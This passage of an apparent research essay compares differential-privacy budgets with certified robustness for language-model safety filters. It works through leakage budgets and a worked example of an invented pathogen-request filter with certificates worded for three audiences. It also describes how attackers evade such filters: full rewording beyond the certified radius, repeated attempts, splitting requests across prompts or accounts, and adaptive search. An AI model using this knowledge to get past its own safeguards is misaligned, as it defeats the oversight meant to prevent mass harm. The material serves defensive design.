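Desfontaines also gives practical reasons for using differential privacy even with a large epsilon. Such systems have held up surprisingly well against realistic attacks, though researchers don't fully understand why, while attackers keep breaking the informal methods. If someone does find a weakness, the institution can lower epsilon until the proof protects people again, whereas raising k from 20 to 30 in k-anonymity may not stop the attack. Staff who have learned to manage a large privacy budget may also manage a smaller one next time.

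Cyffers gives a mathematical reason. Suppose a phone reports a person's favorite emoji out of 3,790 and sends the true one 75% of the time. For a yes-or-no question, randomized response that is truthful 75% of the time has an epsilon of 1.1. For the emojis, epsilon is about 9.3, because the false reports are spread over the other 3,789 and each one is rarely sent. An observer who starts with no idea of the person's answer ends up 75% sure in both cases, but the larger epsilon gives weaker protection against an observer who already knows something. If the observer has narrowed the choice to two emojis, a report of one of them favors it by more than 11,000 to 1.

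The obvious objection to a guarantee with a large privacy budget is that it provides no real protection, and JASON made much the same point about the census. If the proof allows almost certain detection, any observed safety comes from the weakness of today's attackers. An institution could collect the same evidence of safety by attacking a system with no proof. Cyffers defends large budgets but warns of "privacy-washing", citing Apple's first settings as an example.

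The objection is convincing for those settings but less so for the census budget. Restating that budget as a mu shows that it gives weak but real protection. A large budget is meaningful if the institution can derive a limit on the attacker's success that is clearly below certainty. If not, the institution can still use the noise, as Cyffers suggests, without claiming a full privacy guarantee.

Desfontaines's argument also depends on a differentially private version of the data being able to serve the intended purpose, which Google's search data could not have met. Desfontaines notes that about 15% of the queries Google receives each day are completely new, and competitors need such rare queries, but differential privacy would have removed nearly all of them.

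### Where the comparison fails

Dwork explains in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* that differential privacy protects a person whatever else the attacker knows. The protection holds against any method of attack because the proof limits what the output can reveal. A certificate for a language model defense also holds whichever edits the attacker chooses, but only up to a certain number of edits. In differential privacy, the institution fixes the size of the change when it names the privacy unit, whereas someone attacking a language model decides how much to change and can replace every word.

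The certificates for short requests cover about two replaced tokens on average, far too few to cover a full rewording. More noise won't solve this, because the number of edits is a poor measure of meaning. A request can be completely reworded and keep the same purpose, even though changing a single word is sometimes enough to reverse it.

Repeated attempts are a separate problem. An institution can add up the privacy losses from all its releases, but certificates can't be added up this way. Someone who tries 100 different wordings faces 100 decisions, and a certificate for one of them puts no limit on the others. Even the same wording may eventually succeed if the defense checks only a few noisy copies. If the defense fails 1% of the time, independently on each attempt, the chance of at least one failure in 100 attempts is 63%.

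Databases have a similar weakness, since an analyst can repeat a question and average out the fresh noise in each answer. Dwork points out that reusing the first answer doesn't fully solve this, because the system can't always recognize the same question in different words.

LinkedIn deals with this in a service that gives marketers statistics about their audience. According to Desfontaines's list, the same query gets the same noise all day, and a monthly cap limits each analyst's total epsilon to 34.9. The cap works because each query adds a known 0.15 to that total, but nobody knows the equivalent figure for a prompt to a language model.

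A privacy guarantee also lasts longer than a certificate. Developers can retrain VaultGemma on new text, for example, without weakening its guarantee for the old text. A certificate depends on p, the share of noisy copies on which a particular model gives the right verdict. If an update lowers p from 0.99 to 0.80 for some request, the certified radius under Gaussian noise falls from 2.33 to 0.84 times σ. The designer therefore has to measure p again after every update and has no valid certificate until then.

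A single failure of a language model safeguard can also do much more damage than a privacy leak. A leak often harms one person, so an institution can weigh a small risk to each person against the value of the data. The European Commission accepted that someone might identify a few searchers. But one answer that helps somebody build a biological weapon could harm thousands of people. For requests like that, a low average success rate is not very reassuring if attackers can keep trying.

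Designers of language model defenses have one advantage over statistical agencies, the ability to change a defense every day. Nobody can recall published data, so an agency has to choose its noise with future attackers in mind. Desfontaines's advice to lower epsilon after an attack helps only with the next release. A designer can correct a bad threshold within days, so it is reasonable to start with an imperfect setting and learn from complaints. But a harmful answer can't be recalled either, and anyone who downloads an open model can run it without the defense.

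### A leakage budget for whole conversations

The number of edits would matter less if a defense limited what the user learns. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025) propose such a limit in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*. They argue that several harmless answers can add up to harmful knowledge, so a filter that judges each answer separately isn't enough. They compare such filters to early anonymization, which removed names but ignored what people could learn by combining the remaining details.

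Suppose a provider wants to keep users from learning the answer to some forbidden question. Let A be the set of harmful answers, p(a) the user's belief in answer a before the conversation, and p(a | h) the belief after k exchanges, h. The leakage is

Σ p(a | h) · log₂(p(a | h) / p(a)), summed over the answers in A.

The defense must keep the average leakage at or below a limit L for any k questions and for every attacker in an assumed group, each with different starting beliefs. (Glukhov and colleagues write ε for L, but it is not the epsilon of differential privacy.)

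For example, if a question has four possible answers and the user can only guess, belief in the right one starts at 25%. A conversation that raises it to 50% leaks 0.5 × log₂ 2, or 0.5 bits, and one that raises it to 100% leaks 2 bits. The formula gives more weight to beliefs that end up stronger. A rise from 10% to 90% leaks 2.9 bits, but a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% leaks 0.03. Becoming sure of a harmless wrong answer doesn't count as leakage.

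This restores a budget that can be summed across answers. If each answer leaks at most L on average, k answers leak at most kL, plus a term for any dependence between them. That term is zero if the answers are independent once we fix the true answer to the forbidden question. A provider could then cap each user's total leakage. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) derives a related minimum for the number of queries an attacker needs, which is log(1/error) divided by the leakage per query. At 0.1 bits per query and a 1% error rate, the minimum is 67 queries.

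The 2024 version of *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* includes a simple defense, modeled on randomized response, that meets the leakage limit L. The system returns the model's real answer with probability t and an empty one otherwise. If the most revealing answer would leak W bits, setting t to L/W keeps the average leakage within L. Since an empty answer is useless, the model keeps only a share t of its usefulness wherever the provider applies the defense.

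This defense makes the model far less useful. Suppose W is 2 bits and the provider allows a total of 1 bit over 20 questions. L, the limit per question, is then 0.05 bits, and t, the chance of a real answer, is 2.5%, so the user gets an average of half a real answer over the whole conversation. Changing the number of questions doesn't help, because the expected number of real answers is always the total budget divided by W. The provider could apply the defense only to sensitive questions, but it would need a classifier to find them, and the guarantee would depend on that classifier.

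A cleverer defense might waste less, but Glukhov and colleagues prove that every defense of this kind has a cost. What a legitimate user learns can't exceed the sum of three amounts:

- the limit L
- the part of the user's question that the harmful answer would leave open
- what the reply teaches about permitted answers

A toxicologist whose question has the same answer as a poisoner's therefore learns little more than L. Differential privacy mostly avoids this conflict because it hides one person's record while letting general facts through, whereas a language model safeguard has to hide the general fact itself. Cyffers likewise argues that no privacy framework offers much protection when the information to protect is also what someone wants to predict.

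The limit also applies only to average leakage, which is poor protection when one answer is enough to cause harm. If W is 2 bits and t is 5%, the average leakage is 0.1 bits, but the user still gets the full answer one time in 20. A limit on the probability of a large leak would suit dangerous knowledge better.

No one can calculate W for a real language model, because it is a maximum over every possible question and every assumed attacker. Differential privacy requires only the largest change that one record can make to a figure. The rule for adding up leakage also assumes a fixed list of questions, but a real user chooses each question after reading the last answer, which differential privacy allows for. The term for dependence can also be large, as with a coded message and its key, which reveal the message only when combined.

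Glukhov and colleagues measured attacks in their experiments but did not measure this defense. They think unlearning, which removes dangerous knowledge from a model, may be a promising way to meet the limit, but only if the method comes with a guarantee.

A provider can enforce a total limit across conversations only if it knows which ones belong together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) notes that the successes of existing monitors depend on access to the whole shared history, which a provider may not have when people use several accounts.

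Secrets with a known form may be the best place to start. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) finds that a model that refuses to reveal a secret it has been given still leaks information about it through harmless outputs, and suggests that formal limits may be necessary. A designer can at least define leakage for a Social Security number, which has a fixed set of possible values, but there is no such list for harmful knowledge. An earlier paper, *Position* (Glukhov et al.), argues that judging an output by its meaning can be undecidable, which means that no program can do it correctly in every case. Before a provider could set a leakage budget, it would have to decide which questions and answers count as harmful.

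## Choosing a noise level and wording its certificate: a worked example

Someone still has to choose how much noise a safeguard adds. Researchers have proposed formulas for this choice, but the institutions in the privacy cases rarely used them. This section uses an invented language model defense to show what a careful choice would involve instead and how the defense's designers could describe the result.

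### Formulas for choosing epsilon

Hsu, Gaboardi and colleagues (2014), in *Differential Privacy*, found that researchers had used epsilons from 0.01 to 7, often without explanation. Their own method starts from what a study would have to pay its participants. Each person faces some expected cost E from bad events, such as a higher insurance premium, even if they stay out of the study. Taking part can multiply that cost by at most e^ε, so a fair payment is (e^ε − 1) · E. With N participants and a budget of B, the study must satisfy

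(e^ε − 1) · E · N ≤ B

and also meet a target for accuracy. Suppose researchers want to estimate the share of people with some trait to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. About 20,000 participants and an epsilon of 0.0083 are enough. If the budget is $30,000, the study is affordable as long as E is no more than about $182.

Guesses about E heavily affect the answer. Hsu and colleagues consider smokers who fear that their insurer will find out and charge them $1,274 more. They assume a 20% chance that the insurer finds out anyway, which makes E about $255 and the study unaffordable. If they had assumed 14%, E would have been $178 and the study could have gone ahead.

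In *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices*, Abowd and Schmutte (2018) look for the epsilon that is best for society, where the harm from a little more privacy loss equals the benefit from a little more accuracy. They apply this to the federal money that school districts receive for disadvantaged students, which is based on a count of eligible children. Noise in the counts sends some of the money to the wrong districts.

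They assume 13,000 districts, 46 million children and a privacy cost of $1,400 per child for each unit of epsilon, based on losses from identity theft. They measure the harm from misallocation by the square of the error in dollars, and the average squared spending per student is about 20 million. With equal weight on privacy and accuracy, the best epsilon satisfies

ε³ = (4 · 13,000 · 20,000,000) / (46,000,000 · 1,400) ≈ 16,

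so epsilon is about 2.5. A typical district's funding is then off by $2,509. With more weight on accuracy, epsilon rises to 4.74 and the error falls to $1,334. At 0.1, a value closer to what privacy advocates recommend, the error is about $63,000.

The result of "equal weight" depends on the currency unit, because the formula compares dollars of privacy harm with squared dollars of misallocation. The same calculation in cents gives an epsilon of about 11.7. Someone still has to decide how much one kind of harm matters compared with the other.

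Other methods derive epsilon from more familiar quantities. *Differential Privacy* (2015) uses estimation theory to derive it from the margin of error an analyst needs. If a count with Laplace noise must be within 5 of the truth 95% of the time, epsilon has to be about 0.6. In *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds*, Pathiraja and Reiter (2026) have the institution decide how far an attacker's odds of learning a secret may rise, then convert that limit to epsilon. *A Privacy Budgeting Framework for Online Experimentation* (2026) looks for the point where a larger budget brings diminishing returns in a company's experiment, and caps the total risk across all the experiments that someone might link together.

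The Census Bureau was well placed to use the economic method, since Abowd was its chief scientist when it set the 2020 privacy budget. Its committee instead looked for the smallest epsilon that met an accuracy target. *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters* (2022) describes an earlier Bureau project that based its choice of epsilon on graphs of accuracy against privacy loss. The chosen epsilon was far higher than the inventors of differential privacy had envisioned.

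The likely reason is that nobody knows the prices the economic formulas require. Abowd and Schmutte acknowledge that there is "virtually no evidence" on the social value of public statistics. Hsu and colleagues' method also assumes that people are paid and can refuse to take part, but the law requires people to answer the census. An agency can measure accuracy directly, and data users will complain if it is too low. Cyffers argues that the underlying difficulty is estimating risk in a particular context, which any rigorous method would face.

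Without accepted prices, institutions have tended to look at the epsilon values that others have chosen. According to *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026), guidance on epsilon has relied mainly on catalogs of values already in use. Bailie (2026), in *Big Data, Differential Privacy and National Statistical Organisations*, wants more real examples of agencies that set their privacy budgets with a rigorous method.

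### An invented defense

Suppose a company runs an AI assistant for research laboratories. The laboratories send it 10,000 prompts a day, typically 200 tokens long, and the company wants to block requests for help making dangerous pathogens. Its defense makes many copies of each prompt, randomly deletes most of each copy, and uses a detector to check whether the rest looks dangerous. It blocks the prompt if the detector flags more than half of the copies. The company and its test results are invented, but the certified radii follow from published proofs.

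The company is considering whether to keep 20 tokens or 60. Suppose that in both cases the detector flags 99% of the copies of a certain harmful prompt, so p = 0.99. An attacker who changes some tokens can influence only the copies that contain at least one of them. If the defense keeps 20 tokens, the chance that a copy contains none of six changed tokens is

(180/200) · (179/199) · (178/198) · (177/197) · (176/196) · (175/195) ≈ 0.527.

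*Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) proves that the share of flagged copies can then fall by at most 1 − 0.527 = 0.473. At least 0.99 − 0.473 = 0.517 of the copies remain flagged, still a majority. A seventh changed token lowers the guaranteed share to 0.463, less than half, so the certified radius is six tokens.

If the defense keeps 60 tokens, a copy avoids one changed token with probability 140/200 = 0.7, and the guaranteed share is 0.7 − 0.01 = 0.69. With two changed tokens, the guaranteed share is (140/200) · (139/199) − 0.01, or about 0.48, so the certified radius is one.

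| Tokens changed | Guaranteed share flagged, keeping 20 | Guaranteed share flagged, keeping 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 69% |
| 2 | 80% | 48% |
| 4 | 64% | 23% |
| 6 | 52% | 10% |
| 7 | 46% | 7% |

This proof covers only replaced tokens, but many attacks add text. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) also covers insertions and deletions, by deleting each token independently with a fixed probability and closing the gaps. If that probability is 90%, the share of flagged copies after r insertions, deletions or replacements is at least p − 1 + 0.9^r. This bound is 0.521 for six edits and 0.468 for seven, so the radius is six. With 70% deletion, the radius is again one. The company uses this version because it has the same radii as the earlier one and covers more kinds of edits. On average, it keeps 20 tokens of a typical prompt at 90% deletion and 60 at 70%.

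Assuming the same p for both settings favors the one with heavier deletion, since a detector given 20 scattered tokens will probably be less confident than one given 60. At 90% deletion, the radius would drop from six to four if p fell to 0.90, and to two if p fell to 0.75.

How much deletion a detector can tolerate depends on the material. Huang and colleagues tested a malware detector that remained 97.1% accurate after losing 90% of each file, compared with 98.9% for an ordinary detector. The language model that Cheng and colleagues trained on incomplete prompts did much worse on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, scoring 68.3% with 90% of the tokens, 56.1% with 30% and 34.2% with 10%. Guessing would score 25%.

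### How many copies the vote needs

The guaranteed shares describe an ideal vote over every possible deletion, but a real system votes on a sample, as Levine and Feizi point out. With six edits, the guaranteed share is 2.1 percentage points above one half, so a small sample could easily produce the wrong majority. To keep the chance of that below 1 in 10,000, the company needs about 8,000 copies of each prompt, or 80 million detector runs a day. The lighter setting needs about 100 copies to protect against one edit.

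If the company promised protection against five edits instead of six, the guaranteed share would be 58% and about 550 copies would be enough. A real company would probably accept that trade. The example keeps six so that the certificate matches the radius in the table.

### Choosing between the settings

Suppose the company finds that the lighter setting refuses 0.5% of harmless prompts and the heavier one 2%. These rates are assumptions that reflect only the expectation that more deletion causes more mistakes.

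| | Keep 60 | Keep 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Certified radius | 1 token | 6 tokens |
| Harmless prompts refused | 0.5% | 2% |
| False refusals a day | 50 | 200 |
| Chance of at least one false refusal in 50 prompts | 22% | 64% |
| Copies per prompt | About 100 | About 8,000 |

The heavier setting causes about 1,050 additional false refusals a week, but it guarantees protection against edits of two to six tokens, such as replacing a pathogen's name and a few technical terms with code words. If someone tries such an attack once a week, the laboratories receive about 1,050 additional false refusals for each attack stopped. The true figure is probably higher, because the lighter setting would also stop some of these attacks, although without a guarantee.

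For dangerous pathogens, the heavier setting seems better because a missed request could contribute to many deaths, while a known laboratory can appeal a mistaken refusal. The calculation gives the people responsible a specific trade to accept or reject, without putting a dollar value on a missed attack as Abowd and Schmutte's method would require.

### Steps before launch

The company should first state whether the certificate covers a prompt, a conversation or an account. Its defense runs a separate vote for each prompt, so the guarantee doesn't cover a request spread over five prompts in a conversation. The company could run the vote on the whole conversation, but then the limit of six edits would apply to all the text in the conversation combined. Protecting against everything one account might try would also require a limit on the number of attempts.

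Next, the company and the laboratories should agree on acceptance criteria before anyone sees the results, as Israel's health ministry did with its data users. They might agree that:

- at least 80% of 1,000 harmful test prompts must qualify for a six-token certificate
- the defense may refuse at most 2% of harmless prompts overall and 5% in any specialty
- staff must answer an appeal within one working day

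Without the limit for each specialty, virologists who send 500 of the 10,000 daily prompts could receive 100 of the 200 false refusals, so 20% of their prompts would be wrongly refused.

The company can then run the defense in the background for a month without blocking anything. It should publish the refusal rate for each specialty and let laboratories see which of their own prompts the defense would have refused. The harmful test prompts should stay private, since some might be dangerous in themselves. If staff adjust the detector after seeing the results, they need new prompts for the final test, because they may have fitted the detector to the old ones.

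A named committee that includes people from the laboratories and experts in biological security should make the final choice. Engineers can prepare the table of settings, but choosing one is a policy decision, like choosing epsilon for the census.

Bailie warns that a privacy budget can't be a "set-and-forget" decision because public opinion changes. The same applies to the noise setting, and the detector changes as well. The company should measure p again after every update. It should review the setting every six months, and immediately if an attack within the certified radius succeeds or false refusals exceed an agreed limit.

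### Accounting for repeated attempts

A failure chance of 1 in 10,000 sounds tiny, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability f, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |

Using more copies can reduce this risk for a reasonable amount of extra compute. Raising the number from 8,000 to about 12,500 lowers the failure chance to 1 in a million, so the chance that at least one of 10,000 attempts succeeds is about 1%. The company could also pause an account after 20 blocked prompts in a day and have staff review it. With 8,000 copies, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is at most 0.2%, but an attacker with 500 accounts can still make 10,000 attempts.

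Real attackers also learn from their failures. Chen and colleagues attacked a model behind a filter that used no randomness, and their success rate rose from 88% to 99.3% when they let each search run for up to 500 steps instead of 100. The rate fell from 88% to 36% when every search had to start from scratch instead of from an attack that had worked on another prompt. Within the certified radius, such learning can't push the success rate above the figures in the table, because the limit applies to every possible edit. This holds only if the defense draws new random deletions after each prompt arrives, so that the attacker can't plan around them. The certificate doesn't limit the success rate of attacks outside the radius.

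The company can only estimate p, and if it overestimates p for some prompt, that prompt's certificate is wrong from the start, regardless of how many attempts an attacker makes. An attacker who finds such a prompt can use it repeatedly. If the detector flags all 688 copies of a prompt, the company can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.99. But across 1,000 test prompts, that confidence level still allows for about one wrong certificate. Requiring the detector to flag all 1,375 copies of each prompt would reduce the chance of any wrong certificate among the 1,000 to at most 0.1%.

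Opinions differ on how much of this risk is acceptable. *LipNeXt* (2026), which develops certificates that involve no chance, notes that smoothing certificates usually have an error rate below 0.1% and considers even that too high for critical security uses. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, accept more errors to save computation. For one image classifier, their method needed one run instead of 1,950 to certify an image, but it certified 56% of images instead of 70%.

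In return, their guarantee holds only on average. An attack may change the classification of up to 5% of inputs that the method nevertheless approves, and those inputs may all belong to the same group. That could be sensible for classifying photographs when attacks are rare. It suits a filter against dangerous requests less well, because attackers will look for those inputs. A certificate should therefore state whether its failure probability applies to each covered prompt or is an average over many.

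### Three versions of the certificate

Suppose 820 of the 1,000 test prompts qualify for the six-token certificate. The other 180 may still be safe, since, as Zargarbashi and colleagues point out, a missing certificate does not mean that an attack exists. The company could give its engineers this version:

> This certificate applies to 820 harmful test prompts. For each of them, detector version 3 flags at least 99% of copies when the defense deletes each token with probability 0.9. After up to six token insertions, deletions or replacements, the expected share flagged is at least 0.99 − 1 + 0.9^6 = 0.521. The defense blocks a prompt if the detector flags a majority of 8,000 copies. One attempt therefore succeeds with probability below 1 in 10,000, and at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability below 1 − 0.9999^n. Separately, the chance that measurement error put a non-qualifying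 prompt on the list is at most 0.1%. The bound assumes that the defense draws new deletions for every prompt and that the attacker cannot see or predict them. It does not cover other prompts, seven or more edits, requests spread over several prompts, or later versions of the detector.

A regulator needs less mathematics and more about the consequences:

> The company tested 1,000 requests for help with dangerous pathogens. For 820 of them, changing up to six tokens (words or parts of words) gets the request past the filter less than once in 10,000 attempts on average. Over 10,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success could reach 63%, so staff review any account with 20 blocked prompts in a day. These figures assume that nobody can predict the filter's random choices and that the detector has not changed since the test. The chance that the list of 820 contains an error is at most 0.1%.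 The company gives no guarantee for other requests, for larger changes such as complete rewording, or for a request split across several prompts. In a one-month trial, the filter refused 2% of harmless prompts, and no more than 5% in any specialty. The committee that chose this setting will review it within six months.

For a user, the company could write:

> This filter blocks requests for help with dangerous germs. The company tested it on 1,000 such requests. For 820 of them, changing up to six words or parts of words will get past the filter less than once in 10,000 tries on average. Someone who keeps trying is more likely to get past it eventually. These results apply only to the current version of the filter, and only if nobody can predict its random choices. There is a small chance that the test results contain an error. The filter may miss other dangerous requests, including ones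 reworded completely or split into several messages. It also blocks about 2 of every 100 harmless requests. If it blocks yours, you can ask a person to check it.

The company's marketing department might prefer "Certified protection, mathematically proven to stop 99.99% of attacks." That claim is false, although each part of it comes from a real result. The 99.99% is the chance of stopping one attempt with at most six edits to a listed prompt, not the share of all attacks stopped. A reader would also expect protection against rewording, which the proof doesn't cover, and wouldn't know that the filter refuses harmless requests.

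### Which wording choices have evidence behind them

Experiments on privacy explanations support some of these choices. Nanayakkara and colleagues found that odds worked better than sample results, which favors phrases such as "2 of every 100". The label that Smart and colleagues tested also worked, which is a reason to name the attacks the filter may miss. The phrase "certified protection" could raise false expectations, as reassuring descriptions did in the survey by Cummings and colleagues.

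The rest is inference, because none of those experiments used a certificate for a language model filter. Participants also read odds much larger than 1 in 10,000, a figure that people may take to mean "never". Writing separate versions for three audiences, reporting the 63% and including the false refusals all seem sensible, but the experiments didn't test these choices. Bailie thinks openness about the remaining risk could reassure the public or frighten some people away.

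The company could test the certificate's wording before publishing it by showing each version to a few hundred people and asking them true-or-false questions, such as "The filter is guaranteed to stop a completely reworded request." If many people answer "true", the certificate needs rewriting, even though every sentence in it is accurate.
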